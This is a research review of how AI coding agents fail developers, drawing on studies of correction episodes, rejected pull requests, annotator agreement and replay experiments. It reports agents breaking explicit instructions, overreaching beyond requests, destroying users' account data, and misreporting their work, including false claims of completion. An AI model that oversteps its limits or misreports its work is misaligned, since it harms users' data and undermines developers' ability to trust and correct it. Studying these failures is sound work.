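The most common type of user was what Baumann and colleagues call an "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and corrects the details. Few of the developers' corrections came from a change of goal. Expert nitpickers have standards that their first message doesn't fully state, and the agents rarely stopped to ask about them.

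### What the corrections were about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts such corrections by symptom and cause. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. Of these, 5,785 came from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and developers had exported the other 14,789 using a tool called SpecStory. About 60% of all sessions took place in a code editor and the rest at the command line.

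An episode counts only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to what it did. GPT-5.4 read each session and drafted 29,896 candidate episodes, then checked each one against the messages it had quoted as evidence. This left 16,118 episodes, and two human annotators judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine. The model then gave each episode one or more symptoms:

| Symptom | What the agent did | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
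|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Broke an explicit instruction or restriction | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread intent | Acted on a wrong interpretation of the request | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | Misreported the state of its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Faulty implementation | Attempted the right task and wrote incorrect code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
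| Wrong project diagnosis | Misunderstood the code or the technical problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Self-initiated overreach | Did something beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Operational error | Ran a malformed command or used a tool wrongly | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

Each episode also has one or two causes, though these labels are less reliable, since two human annotators agreed on only 65% of them in a test sample. The last column below is inferred from the definitions and isn't part of the study:

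| Cause | What it means | Share of episodes | Where was the needed fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following failure | The agent didn't follow a clear instruction, and nothing more specific explains why | 36.49% | In the conversation |
| Cannot determine | The log shows the failure but not its source | 26.85% | Unknown |
| Underspecified instruction | The request left a gap, and the agent filled it wrongly | 15.36% | Usually with the developer |
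| Premature action | The agent acted before learning enough about the project's current state | 11.11% | Usually in the project |
| Scope overreach | The agent knew what the developer wanted and did more | 9.47% | Not an information failure |
| Context loss | The agent contradicted something established earlier in the conversation | 4.30% | In the conversation |
| Default-driven override | The agent followed its usual practice against a stated preference | 2.44% | In the conversation |

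Tang and colleagues report that underspecified instructions were a cause in 44.10% of the misread-intent episodes. Misread-intent episodes made up 26.95% of the total, so this is 11.9% of all episodes (about 1,900). In one of them, a developer asked "could we paginate?", expecting page-by-page navigation. The agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls, and the developer had to ask how to reach the next page.

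Failure to follow instructions was a cause in 73.68% of the constraint violations, or 28.2% of all episodes (about 4,550). So agents broke a clear instruction more than twice as often as they misread an incomplete one.

However, the larger figure doesn't explain much, because "instruction-following failure" is a residual label for cases where the agent disobeyed and no reason is apparent from the log. The label can also hide the agent's lack of knowledge. In one case, a developer wanted to let users log in without passwords, and the agent changed the configuration of the service that stored their accounts. The change destroyed existing users' data, and the agent then proposed further changes that would have deleted the accounts again.

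The study labels this episode a constraint violation caused by instruction-following failure. But the evidence it quotes begins with the developer's furious message after the data was gone, and its description says the agent should have inferred the constraint once the loss was visible. The agent may not have known before that message that its change would replace the account store, but it knew afterwards and nearly did the same thing again.

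Grouping the causes by where the needed fact was gives rough shares. Underspecified instructions and premature actions, which are mostly missing context in the broad sense, account for 20% to 26% of episodes. The range allows for episodes that have both labels. Causes where the developer had already supplied the fact account for 37% to 43%. If missing context also caused all the undetermined episodes, its share in the broad sense could reach 53%.

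Over half of the recorded sessions in the TiGanEval study began with an incomplete instruction, so such instructions are probably much more common than the complaints they lead to. Presumably, agents fill in many of the missing details acceptably, or developers supply them before anything goes wrong.

### Do agents repeat mistakes in the next session?

If agents can't learn on the job, developers should have to repeat the same corrections. Tang and colleagues compared adjacent sessions in the same repository. The chance that a session contained at least one episode was 51.9% if the previous session had one and 33.6% if it didn't.

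Particular symptoms also tended to recur. Among pairs in which both sessions contained episodes, the second session was 4.1 times as likely as usual to have an operational error if the first had one. The ratio was 1.61 for faulty implementations and above 1 for all seven symptoms.

Operational errors are the kind of mistake a simple memory could prevent. In one example, an agent joined two commands with "&&" in PowerShell, the Windows command line, but the installed version doesn't accept it. An agent that remembered which shell the developer used would not need to find out again. But operational errors make up only 2.87% of episodes, so preventing all of them would spare developers few corrections.

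The recurrence of other symptoms is weaker evidence. A difficult project or a developer who complains readily will produce complaints in session after session, even if the agent never repeats a mistake. Faulty implementations are also far more common in editors than at the command line, so repositories whose developers always use an editor will tend to show them repeatedly. The study doesn't report how often a developer had to make the same correction twice, which would be the most direct evidence.

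### How the mix of corrections changed

The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. This may be partly because command-line sessions became more common towards the end of the period. These sessions have fewer episodes per message (0.051, compared with 0.132 in editors).

Among the remaining episodes, the shares of wrong diagnoses, overreach and faulty implementations fell, while the shares of constraint violations and inaccurate self-reporting rose. When the researchers analysed editors and the command line separately, the rise in constraint violations was statistically significant in both, but the rise in inaccurate self-reporting was not significant in either.

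Wrong project diagnosis fell as a share of problems, which is some evidence against the view that agents mainly need to build up knowledge of a project over time. If that view were right, wrong diagnosis should have been among the most persistent problems. The fall fits Lambert's argument that models are getting better at picking up context within a session, though better instruction files could have had the same effect.

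Constraint violations are a different problem, because the developer has usually stated the rule. As with other information the agent has but doesn't use, storing a copy of the rule would help less than a correction that changed the agent's behaviour. The share of constraint violations may have risen because developers started writing more rules, which would give agents more to break, so the rise doesn't prove that agents became worse at following them.

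### Which corrections never reach the logs

The study can count only complaints that developers typed. Tang and colleagues point out that constraint violations and overreach tend to provoke a message, while a developer may fix a small coding error in the editor without comment. The true share of constraint violations is therefore probably lower than 38%. In SWE-chat, developers left about 30% of the code that agents wrote out of the final commits, and they presumably didn't explain every omission to the agent.

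Developers may silently fix violations of unwritten conventions. If an agent puts a test in the wrong folder, moving the file can take less time than explaining where tests belong. When a developer moves it without telling the agent, the agent has no correction to learn from and the researchers can't count the episode.

Missing context also makes an episode hard to label, because the annotator may lack the same fact as the agent. When GPT-5.4 checked the candidate episodes, it dropped about 1,200 because the claim depended on project facts that the evidence didn't show, such as the correct value of a setting or the contents of a file the developer had mentioned. Many of these were probably false alarms, and dropping them avoids labelling failures without evidence. But it also removes real failures that can't be explained without knowledge of the project.

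The same difficulty affects the remaining episodes. The cause was undetermined in about half of the faulty implementations. An agent can produce a wrong total because it made a logical error or because it didn't know the company's pricing rule, and the developer may reply only that the total is wrong.

The choice of projects probably lowers the count further. Both datasets come from public repositories and from developers willing to share their logs, and Tang and colleagues say private projects and internal company work are under-represented. An outsider would expect those projects to have the most unwritten knowledge.

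### Why maintainers reject agents' code

Many agents submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers review and then either merge or close. If agents often break project conventions, those violations should be among the reasons maintainers reject their pull requests.

Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, sampled 600 rejected pull requests from five agents and could categorise 562. The largest groups were closed without any meaningful human response (228), duplicated other work (142) or failed automated builds or tests (99). Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, examined 326 proposed bug fixes. Of these, 22.1% addressed a problem that another pull request had solved, 18.1% failed tests, and 15.3% were incorrect or incomplete.

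Two similar studies give more detail on context. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 rejected pull requests from agents and 109 from people. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) covers 306 rejected bug fixes.

None of the four reports a total for conventions and context, but each has categories that come close:

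| Study | No review or no clear reason | Closest categories to conventions or context | Share of all rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 40.6% | Unwanted feature, licence rules, wrong branch | 5.3% |
| Alam and colleagues | 8.6% | Maintainers declined the fix after review | 4.9% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 69.0% | Wrong location, too large, not in the community's interest, inaccessible information | 4.4% |
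| Abujadallah and colleagues | 49.3% | Wrong approach, misunderstood requirements, wrong repository | 3.9% |

Leaving out the rejections with no review or clear reason raises these shares to between 5% and 14%. The close agreement in the last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four studies sampled the same dataset, AIDev, whose pull requests date from January to August 2025. The choice of categories is also a matter of judgement. For example, a maintainer who declines a fix after review may have a purely technical reason.

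Only Nakashima and colleagues have a category that matches unavailable information. It covers cases where the agent could not access something it needed, such as private data or a separate repository. Just two of the agents' rejected pull requests fall into it, which is 0.4% of all their rejections and 1.2% of those with a stated reason.

Counting duplicate pull requests as missing context would make more difference than any of these categories, raising the figure for Ehsani and colleagues from 5.3% to 30.6%. A team member often knows what colleagues are working on, and an agent could check the list of open pull requests. But sometimes the other pull request did not exist yet. In one of the study's examples, the maintainers closed pull request 706 in favour of 715, which, judging by its number, came later.

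Failed tests are also ambiguous evidence of missing context. Abujadallah and colleagues found them in 6.9% of rejections and infer that agents often lack information on how a project writes and runs its tests. That may be true, but incorrect code also fails tests, and the study doesn't separate the two causes. "Context" can also mean something other than missing knowledge. According to Nakashima and colleagues, an earlier study of Claude Code, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), found that most rejections stemmed from project context, such as competing solutions and oversized pull requests.

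A study of rejected pull requests alone may miss broken conventions, because a maintainer can often fix one and merge the change. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 364 merged pull requests. In 15.4% of them, reviewers either gave feedback that the agent acted on or changed the code themselves. The feedback and fixes commonly concerned missing tests, the setup of automated checks or the project's own conventions, and less often the core function of the code.

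### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 patches as if they were ordinary contributions. Five models had written the patches for SWE-bench Verified issues. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and did not know which patches came from AI. They would have accepted only 68% of the human patches, so some rejections reflect individual taste or changed standards.

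After adjusting for this, METR estimates that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests. On average, agents scored about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under automatic grading.

The maintainers chose one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Poor quality covers both code that ignores the project's standards and code that would be too long or untidy in any project, so the study gives no separate share for ignoring standards. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) reported similar results on 18 harder tasks. Agents often wrote code that worked but needed better tests, formatting or general quality before anyone could use it.

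Newer models did better on quality. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable patches barely rose, but many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model tested, mainly improved on quality. None of these models had a memory of earlier work for the maintainers, so some of what the reviewers wanted must have required only general skill or information visible in the code.

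The models had probably seen the code and discussions of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest in training, because all three are well-known public projects. They wouldn't have that advantage with a company's private code. But the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch after the first review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems and doesn't claim that the rejections show a fundamental limit.

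## How far do annotators agree on why an agent failed?

Every share reported so far depends on people or language models choosing one explanation when others may also fit. The failed git run had at least three defensible causes. Whether two annotators pick the same cause depends on how clear the categories are and on what the annotators saw and discussed before anyone compared their labels.

### The reported figures

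*Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, the October 2026 study of failures in GitHub discussions and research papers, reports that agreement rose during the project. In a pilot, Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the boundaries between narrow failure types were unclear. The researchers rewrote the definitions, added rules for doubtful cases and then made no further changes to either. A second annotator practised on separate records before labelling 150 GitHub failures and 80 failures from papers, without seeing the existing labels. For the taxonomy's 65 failure types, kappa was 0.65 on the GitHub failures and 0.72 on the failures from papers.

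That is a fair test of whether a newcomer can apply the definitions, but these records were easier to label than a complete run. A language model had split each GitHub discussion into fragments with one fault each, and people had checked the splits, so the annotators didn't have to agree on which of several faults mattered most.

Other studies from 2026 compared different kinds of annotators:

- Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *BenchTrace*, had two language models mark failures in text games, simulated household tasks, online shopping and similar work.
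- Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, compared a language model with human reviewers. Both looked for hallucinations in runs by agents that monitor industrial equipment. The study counts any claim or action that conflicts with the evidence, the task or the agent's role.
- Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, asked three graduate students to label synthetic runs in which an agent did something unsafe.
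- Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, compared a model with one person on what an agent was doing at each step, such as planning or reasoning. These labels describe behaviour, not causes of failure.

| Study | Labels | Annotators | Stage of measurement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues (MAST) | 14 failure modes | People | After discussing small batches of runs and revising the definitions | Kappa 0.88 |
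| Zhao, Li and colleagues (command line) | Nine causes, one per run | Two people | After both had seen a model's draft | Kappa 0.83 |
| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, pilot | Failure types and other labels | Not comparable with the later check | Before the researchers revised the definitions | Kappa about 0.3 to 0.4 |
| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, later check | 65 failure types | Two people | After practice on other records, with earlier labels hidden | Kappa 0.65 and 0.72 |
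| Tang and colleagues | One or two causes per complaint | Two people | On a test sample | 65% exact matches |
| Li and colleagues | 14 failure modes, 50 runs | Three people, each compared with the final labels | After an audit of the final labels | 67.3% matches |
| Huang and colleagues | 4 to 15 failure modes, depending on the task | Two models | After both had seen a rule-based draft, before human review | Kappa 0.23 to 0.64 |
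| Badave and colleagues | Five types of hallucination, 225 runs | A model and a person | With the model's verdict in the reviewer's file | Kappa 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Zhao, Gao and colleagues | Whether a step contains reasoning, 56 steps | A model and a person | In a check on a small sample | Kappa 0.14 |

The two highest agreement figures come from studies whose annotators had already shared a draft or discussed their labels. Agreement on causes was moderate at best where annotators worked more independently.

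The percentages in the table would be lower as kappas. If every complaint in Tang and colleagues' study had one cause, annotators who picked causes at random, each as often as it appeared in the study, would match about 22% of the time. The study's 65% agreement would then correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.55, below McHugh's recommended minimum of 0.60. This estimate is rough because exact matching is a strict test when some complaints have two causes.

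Raw agreement and kappa can differ much more for rare labels. Badave and colleagues' "referential" hallucination type covers references to things that don't exist or never happened. The model's and reviewers' labels for this type matched in 204 of 225 runs (91%), but in 201 of those, neither had found anything. Of the 24 runs flagged by either, only three were flagged by both, which gives a kappa of 0.18. Labels for missing information could have the same problem if such failures are rare.

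Researchers can also disagree about whether a taxonomy covers a failure at all. The earlier finding that about 63% of failures on GitHub fall outside MAST came from comparing whole types in the two taxonomies. When the researchers checked 50 individual failures, they judged that 39 fell outside MAST, while the type-by-type comparison put 33 outside. The two methods agreed on 36 failures, but about 30 would match by chance alone, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.32. The 63% figure is therefore much less certain than the size of the dataset suggests.

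### What can raise agreement without improving the labels

In the command-line study, both annotators saw a model's draft label before choosing a cause. They agreed whenever both accepted it, even if neither would have chosen that cause alone. The kappa of 0.83 therefore measures how consistently they reviewed draft labels. They would probably have agreed less often without the drafts.

ATBench gives an idea of how much a draft label might matter. It generated each unsafe run from a plan that specified the failure mode. Reviewers then audited all the labels and replaced those that the run didn't adequately support, changing 67 failure-mode labels among the 497 unsafe runs, or about 13%. But when the three students chose labels themselves for 50 runs, 33% of their choices differed from the final labels.

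Part of the gap arises because the instructions let reviewers keep any reasonable label, even if they would have preferred another. This also means a shared draft can raise agreement, since reviewers tend to keep the drafted label when two labels are defensible. A draft can also make labels more accurate, and here the planned failure mode may well describe the failure better than a student's choice. But agreement would be just as high if both reviewers accepted a wrong draft.

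Model suggestions may have had a similar effect in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*. On the GitHub failures, the human annotator's agreement was 0.81 with a language model and 0.65 with the second person. The model may have been unusually good at applying the definitions, but the researchers had also used model suggestions as candidate labels, which could have brought the human labels closer to the model's. The two figures also come from different samples, since the model labelled the full dataset and the second person only 150 failures.

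MAST's annotators relied on discussion, which improves the labels if it clears up a vague definition but can also lead annotators to settle a disputed case by convention. Under the rule in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, annotators assign a failure to the workflow stage where the fault entered, if there is evidence of it, and otherwise to the stage where it first became visible. If a run's record is too poor to show where the fault entered, two people who follow this rule will agree, but they will be labelling the symptom.

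Agreement also rises when categories are broad. In Badave and colleagues' study, the model and the reviewers agreed on whether a run contained any hallucination in 79% of runs. In the 141 runs where both found one, they chose exactly the same types only 58% of the time.

Broad categories can hide disagreement about whether missing context caused a failure. If one annotator labels the git run "false premise" and another labels it "premature action", they disagree about the cause. But they agree completely if a study reports only the wider epistemic group, which includes both failures where the agent didn't look for information and failures where it had the information but didn't use it.

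Annotators usually know how the run ended, so they start from the same point. If git reports at step 23 that the agent is not in a repository, for example, they will look back for the step where it should have entered one. The mistake is far harder to see without knowing how the run ended. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed most of the failed command-line runs when it saw only their beginnings.

Knowing the outcome can help an annotator find the error, but it can also make a reasonable early decision look careless. Badave and colleagues' reviewers had particular trouble with runs in which an agent used an unsuitable tool but reached the right answer by luck, because the correct outcome made the mistake harder to spot.

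Some agreement figures leave out the cases where annotators disagreed most. Huang and colleagues calculated kappa only for failures that both annotating models had marked as "core", meaning important to the outcome, and had placed at roughly the same steps. A failure that only one model noticed didn't lower kappa. Both models also started from the same rule-based draft. Even so, kappa was 0.30 for text adventure games and 0.23 for BabyAI, a set of grid navigation tasks.

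The researchers attribute the low values to more complex taxonomies for those two tasks. The number of categories doesn't explain them, because the text games have 6 failure modes and BabyAI has 9, while simulated science experiments have 15 and a kappa of 0.53. The text-game categories may simply be hard to tell apart. One covers an agent that never tries the correct action in the right room, and another covers an agent that tries it at the wrong time or on the wrong object. A human expert resolved conflicts over core failures before the labels were released, so the final dataset may be better than these figures suggest.

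The same study also tested a rule for deciding whether an agent had repeated an earlier failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a person judged 180 cases and agreed on 132. The rule was 81.8% accurate on those 132. The researchers excluded the other 48 cases, where the answer was presumably less clear. Discarding disputed cases may make the remaining labels more reliable, but the accuracy figure then no longer applies to the full set of failures.

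### How well language models find the step and the cause

Language models now do much of the labelling, but they did poorly in early tests of finding the source of a failure. The 2025 study that introduced Who&When, the collection of multi-agent failures, found that the best automatic method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of runs. The best accuracy for identifying the decisive step was 14.2%. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 148 agent runs in which people had marked the errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 11% at identifying both the location and category of an error.

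These scores count the human label as correct, which is more doubtful when the label identifies a step than when it marks a final result as wrong. In its annotations for Wang, Wen and colleagues, for example, Claude often placed the origin of an error before the step that people had marked. A model that looks for the first mistake will often lose marks on a test of finding the decisive one.

Results from 2026 are higher on some tasks, but the tasks differ:

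| Study | What the model had to identify | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | The decisive step | 14.2% |
| TRAIL, 2025 | An error's location and category | About 11% |
| Bi and colleagues, 2026 | Which of ten failure types the researchers had inserted | 42% to 46% |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | The failure mode, given the correct steps | 55.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | Whether there was a failure, then where it was and what kind | Below 30% |
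| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Which of eight sources introduced the risk | 46.8% |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Which of 14 failure modes followed | 16.5% |

In Huang and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 chose the correct failure mode 55.8% of the time after the researchers had told it where to look. Its one-sentence explanations scored higher, averaging 0.75 out of 1, so the model often described roughly the right failure but put it in a different category. The explanation score is somewhat generous because it allows half marks. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the two models that had produced the original annotations.

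Newer models can still struggle to identify why an agent failed. GPT-5.4 recognised 87% of the unsafe runs in ATBench but named the right failure mode in only 13.5% of them. The best score, 16.5%, came from a small model specialised for agent safety. The students' 67.3% on a sample of the same runs shows that the categories cause some of the difficulty, but that people can still apply them far better than these models can.

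Using several models doesn't remove the ambiguity. In *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, three models received the same final responses, correct answers and list of failure types. The models often agreed on whether a run had succeeded but differed on why it had failed. In one run, the system replied that its tools couldn't determine the country of origin of a member of a regional parliament in India. One model labelled this an "empty prediction" and another a "wrong fact/entity".

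Neither label records the system's explanation that it had no way to get the information. The system may have been wrong about its tools, but an annotator studying missing context would need to check that claim. Under either label, the run would be counted only as a bad answer.

A judge can also miss the failure because it doesn't have the full record. Ma and colleagues describe a system that produced the correct answer several times but kept reviewing it and never finished. A model given only the final response and the message history could mark this as a success, but the monitoring software recorded that the run never ended properly.

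A model that labels agents' behaviour can miss a whole category. In the 56 steps that Zhao, Gao and colleagues checked, a person found memory-related behaviour in 13 (23%), while the model, GPT-OSS-120B, found none. The researchers then used the model's labels for more than 900,000 steps.

### How labelling errors change a share

Even fairly accurate annotators can produce a misleading estimate of the share of failures due to one cause, especially a rare one. Suppose missing context caused 100 of 1,000 failed runs. Annotators correctly flag 80% of those 100 runs, or 80, and wrongly flag 10% of the other 900, or 90. The published share would be 17% (170 of 1,000), when the true share is 10%. More than half of the flagged runs would have some other cause.

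In general, if *s* is the share of true cases that annotators catch and *f* is the share of other cases that they wrongly flag, then:

observed share = (true share × s) + ((1 − true share) × f)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10. The formula works only if annotators do better than chance, meaning *s* is larger than *f*.

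With the same error rates, the direction of the distortion depends on how common the cause is:

| True share | Observed share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 33% | 33% |
| 60% | 52% |

Labelling errors make rare causes look more common than they are and common causes look rarer. If annotators wrongly apply the missing-context label to 10% of failures, a study could report that missing context caused 10% of failures when it caused none. That error rate is high for a strictly defined label, but annotators who tend to see missing context everywhere could reach it.

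A model can also underestimate how common a failure is. If we treat the human labels in Badave and colleagues' study as correct, the model caught only 3 of the 17 runs with referential hallucinations and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 208. In total it flagged 4.4% of runs, compared with 7.6% for the human reviewers.

When a model catches so few true cases, a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the corrected share a lot. In this example, *s* is about 18% and *f* about 3.4%, and the formula recovers the reviewers' 7.6%. A false-alarm rate one percentage point lower would give a corrected share of almost 14%, and one point higher would give less than 1%. Measuring the rate that precisely would take a much larger sample.

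Two annotators can also report similar shares while disagreeing about individual runs. In the same study, the model flagged 104 runs for "procedural" hallucinations, such as skipped steps or false claims of completion, and the reviewers flagged 95. The totals are close because the 26 runs that only the model flagged were partly offset by the 17 that only the reviewers flagged. Similar percentages in two studies are therefore weak evidence that their annotators would label the same failure the same way.

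To use the formula, researchers need error rates measured on a sample whose causes they know independently. Kappa doesn't measure these rates, because two annotators who make the same mistakes agree perfectly. Most studies have only expert labels to compare with, so a correction brings the share closer to what the experts would have reported. To check whether the experts themselves are right about the cause, researchers have to change something in the run and see whether the failure goes away.

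### When a correct run is recorded as a failure

All of these calculations assume the runs really failed. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that Liu, Liu and colleagues used in their study of automated bug fixing. The audit examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that could reject correct solutions.

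That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if no task outside the audit had the same problem. Developers had already screened these tasks for unclear specifications, so human review doesn't reliably remove such faults.

A study of failures is likely to over-represent faulty tasks, because it includes correct runs that fail a bad test but excludes correct runs on good tasks. Some of the patches that Liu, Liu and colleagues attributed to flawed reasoning or missing knowledge may have been acceptable solutions. An annotator explaining a failure can nearly always find something in the record to blame, since successful runs also contain mistakes.

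The share of failures attributed to missing context depends on how annotators treat a requirement that appears only in a hidden test. Suppose 100 recorded failures include 8 caused by missing workplace knowledge and 20 correct runs rejected by bad tests. If annotators leave out the 20, the share is 8 in 80, or 10%. If they keep the 20 and attribute them to the task, the share is 8%. But if they decide that the agent lacked a necessary fact in those 20 runs, such as a function name that the test required and the issue never mentioned, the share rises to 28%.

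OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro in 2026, the benchmark from which Wang, Huang and colleagues took their failed patches. The Wang and Huang team's check for false claims somewhat reduces the risk of blaming an agent for a bad test, because an agent that didn't know about a hidden requirement would usually have made no claim about it. Any runs that failed for this reason are probably among the 61 in which the team found no false claim behind the defect.

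Tests can also be too lenient. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. A failure study that relies on these tests therefore leaves out many flawed patches, including some that break the project's own standards. It will miss some cases where knowledge of the project might have helped, however well its annotators agree on the rest.

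## Does the failure disappear when its labelled cause is removed?

Labelling the cause of a failure implies that the run would have gone better without that cause. If the git run failed because the agent assumed it was inside the repository, the agent should have done better if it had checked its location at step 2. Annotators who only read the record have to guess whether that is true. Researchers can test the guess by restoring the run to the blamed step, changing that step and letting the agent continue.

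Some failed runs will pass on a second try without any correction, because agents rarely do exactly the same thing twice. Suppose researchers correct the blamed step in 100 failed runs and 30 of them then pass. If 12 also pass when restarted from the same point with nothing changed, the correction accounts for only about 18 of the passes. A correction can also contain a hint. Telling the git agent that it is in /app supplies a fact, but also suggests that its location matters.

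If a run still fails after the blamed step is corrected, that step may still have been a cause of the original failure, because the run may contain another error. Wang, Huang and colleagues often found this when they replayed failed code patches.

### Replaying failed runs

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated this kind of test for multi-agent systems. A language model splits the record of a failed run into trials, each beginning with a new plan. It identifies a suspect step in each trial and uses that diagnosis to edit either the orchestrator's plan or the orchestrator's instructions to another agent. The system then continues from the edited step with everything before it unchanged.

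With Magentic-One, the edits turned 18% of failed trials into successes on tasks from AssistantBench and 28% on tasks from GAIA, two benchmarks for general-purpose assistants. With AG2, they turned 49% of failed trials on school maths problems into successes. Many of the trials that kept failing neither confirmed nor refuted the diagnosis, because a diagnosis is refuted only if the agents faithfully carry out the edit and still fail. The tests confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the diagnoses, depending on the tasks.

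These recovery rates don't show how many failures came from missing context. An edited instruction may supply a missing fact, but it may also correct an argument or clarify the orchestrator's intention, and a new plan may avoid the problem. The edits also can't give an agent a new ability, such as searching within a web page, so a failure caused by lacking one may persist even when the diagnosis is correct.

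Ma, Zhang and colleagues also found that several edits could each rescue the same task. In one run from the Who&When collection, the agents made four attempts to find a web page. In the second, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. Correcting either agent might have helped. When two repairs both work, each points to a real cause, and rerunning the task can't determine which cause to record if the scheme allows only one label per run. According to the researchers, AgentDebug, a tool by Zhu and colleagues, tests diagnoses in a similar way but doesn't focus on multi-agent systems.

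Another kind of test has the model retry a failed operation outside the run. *Aegis* (2025) describes failures in which an agent had gathered the information it needed but didn't use it correctly. With GPT-4.1, these made up 33% of failures in customer-relations software, 60% in file systems, 75% in airline bookings and 88% in retail. The model consistently got failed operations on tool output right when given them alone, and it could also apply a company's rules correctly in isolation. The researchers attribute the failures to distraction from the rest of the input.

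But whoever isolates an operation has already done part of the agent's work by picking out the output or rule that matters. The model can evidently process that information once it is selected, but selecting it may have been the hard part.

### Completing the request

Other experiments supply the supposedly missing material at the start and compare failure rates. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Buildrix*, did this with eight building-engineering tasks, such as predicting how many people will be in a building the next day. Engineers who had done the work in real projects described each task as if assigning it to a colleague. A language model then questioned them until the request specified seven things, including the data, the output files and the scoring.

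Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted the original request, the structured request, and the structured request with the engineer's own advice. An AI grader gave each failed run one main cause:

| Main cause | Original request | Structured request | Structured request with expert advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear requirements | 101 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty environment | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| Execution mistake | 0 | 9 | 15 |
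| Weak method | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Unfinished run | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| All failures | 120 of 126 runs | 30 of 143 runs | 45 of 142 runs |

In matched runs on the seven of eight tasks that had a separate original request, success rose by 71 percentage points, from 5% to 76%, once the requirements were clear. The grader had blamed unclear requirements in 80% of the runs on original requests. Most of the failures blamed on unclear requirements therefore went away, which is unusually good support for a causal label.

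It is less clear what kind of information the agents lacked. On a task to collect weather data, all nine Claude runs retrieved the right data but failed because the request hadn't asked for coordinate columns. Other agents delivered one combined file when the scoring required seven daily files. The structured request included the scoring rules and the marks needed to pass, and 30% of the language model's questions to the engineers were about scoring.

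An agent with long experience of a firm might know which columns a colleague expects, but it couldn't know a pass mark that nobody had set yet. The original requests left the scoring vague or missing in all eight tasks, and the agents had nobody to ask. In this report's terms, the 101 failures come from a mixture of unavailable information and faulty tasks, which the grader's label doesn't separate.

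Failures from all other causes rose from 15% of runs to 21% when the requests became clear. The unclear requests had probably hidden some of these problems, because a run that delivers the wrong files fails whether or not its calculations are right. Someone who saw only the first column of the table might conclude that these agents never make execution mistakes.

The expert advice included procedures, practical tips, common mistakes and sometimes code. Adding it reduced the success rate from 79% to 68%. Failures from weak methods rose from 6 to 10, when they should have fallen if agents had been failing because they didn't know the engineers' methods. On a heat pump modelling task, 15 of the 18 runs with the engineer's workflow followed it step by step and matched the engineer's score of 94.4. Eleven runs that examined the model's errors at each outdoor temperature found an operating mode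 the engineer had missed, and scored at least 99.5.

With only eight tasks, this isn't strong evidence that expert advice harms agents in general. Average scores fell on six tasks and rose on two. If advice made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 29% of the time.

The study also shows how a label can depend on which agent has a problem. One task required EnergyPlus, a program that simulates a building's energy use. The GPT agents replaced the simulation with a simpler model of their own. The Claude agents searched the machine and found a copy of EnergyPlus, and they scored 100 every time with the structured request. Jiang, Qi and colleagues treat this as a tool-access problem and say the affected runs need repeating. But if the GPT agents could have reached the same copy, they failed because they didn't look for it.

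### Giving agents a guide to the project

Many software projects give coding agents some of the maintainers' knowledge in a file, often called AGENTS.md, that explains how to build and test the code and which conventions to follow. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested such files using tasks based on changes that three Python projects had already accepted. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each attempted every task three times in each condition. Runs were judged by the project's own tests, which the agents couldn't see.

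| Condition | Claude Code (15 tasks) | Codex (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full guide always in the input | 55.6% | 56.9% |
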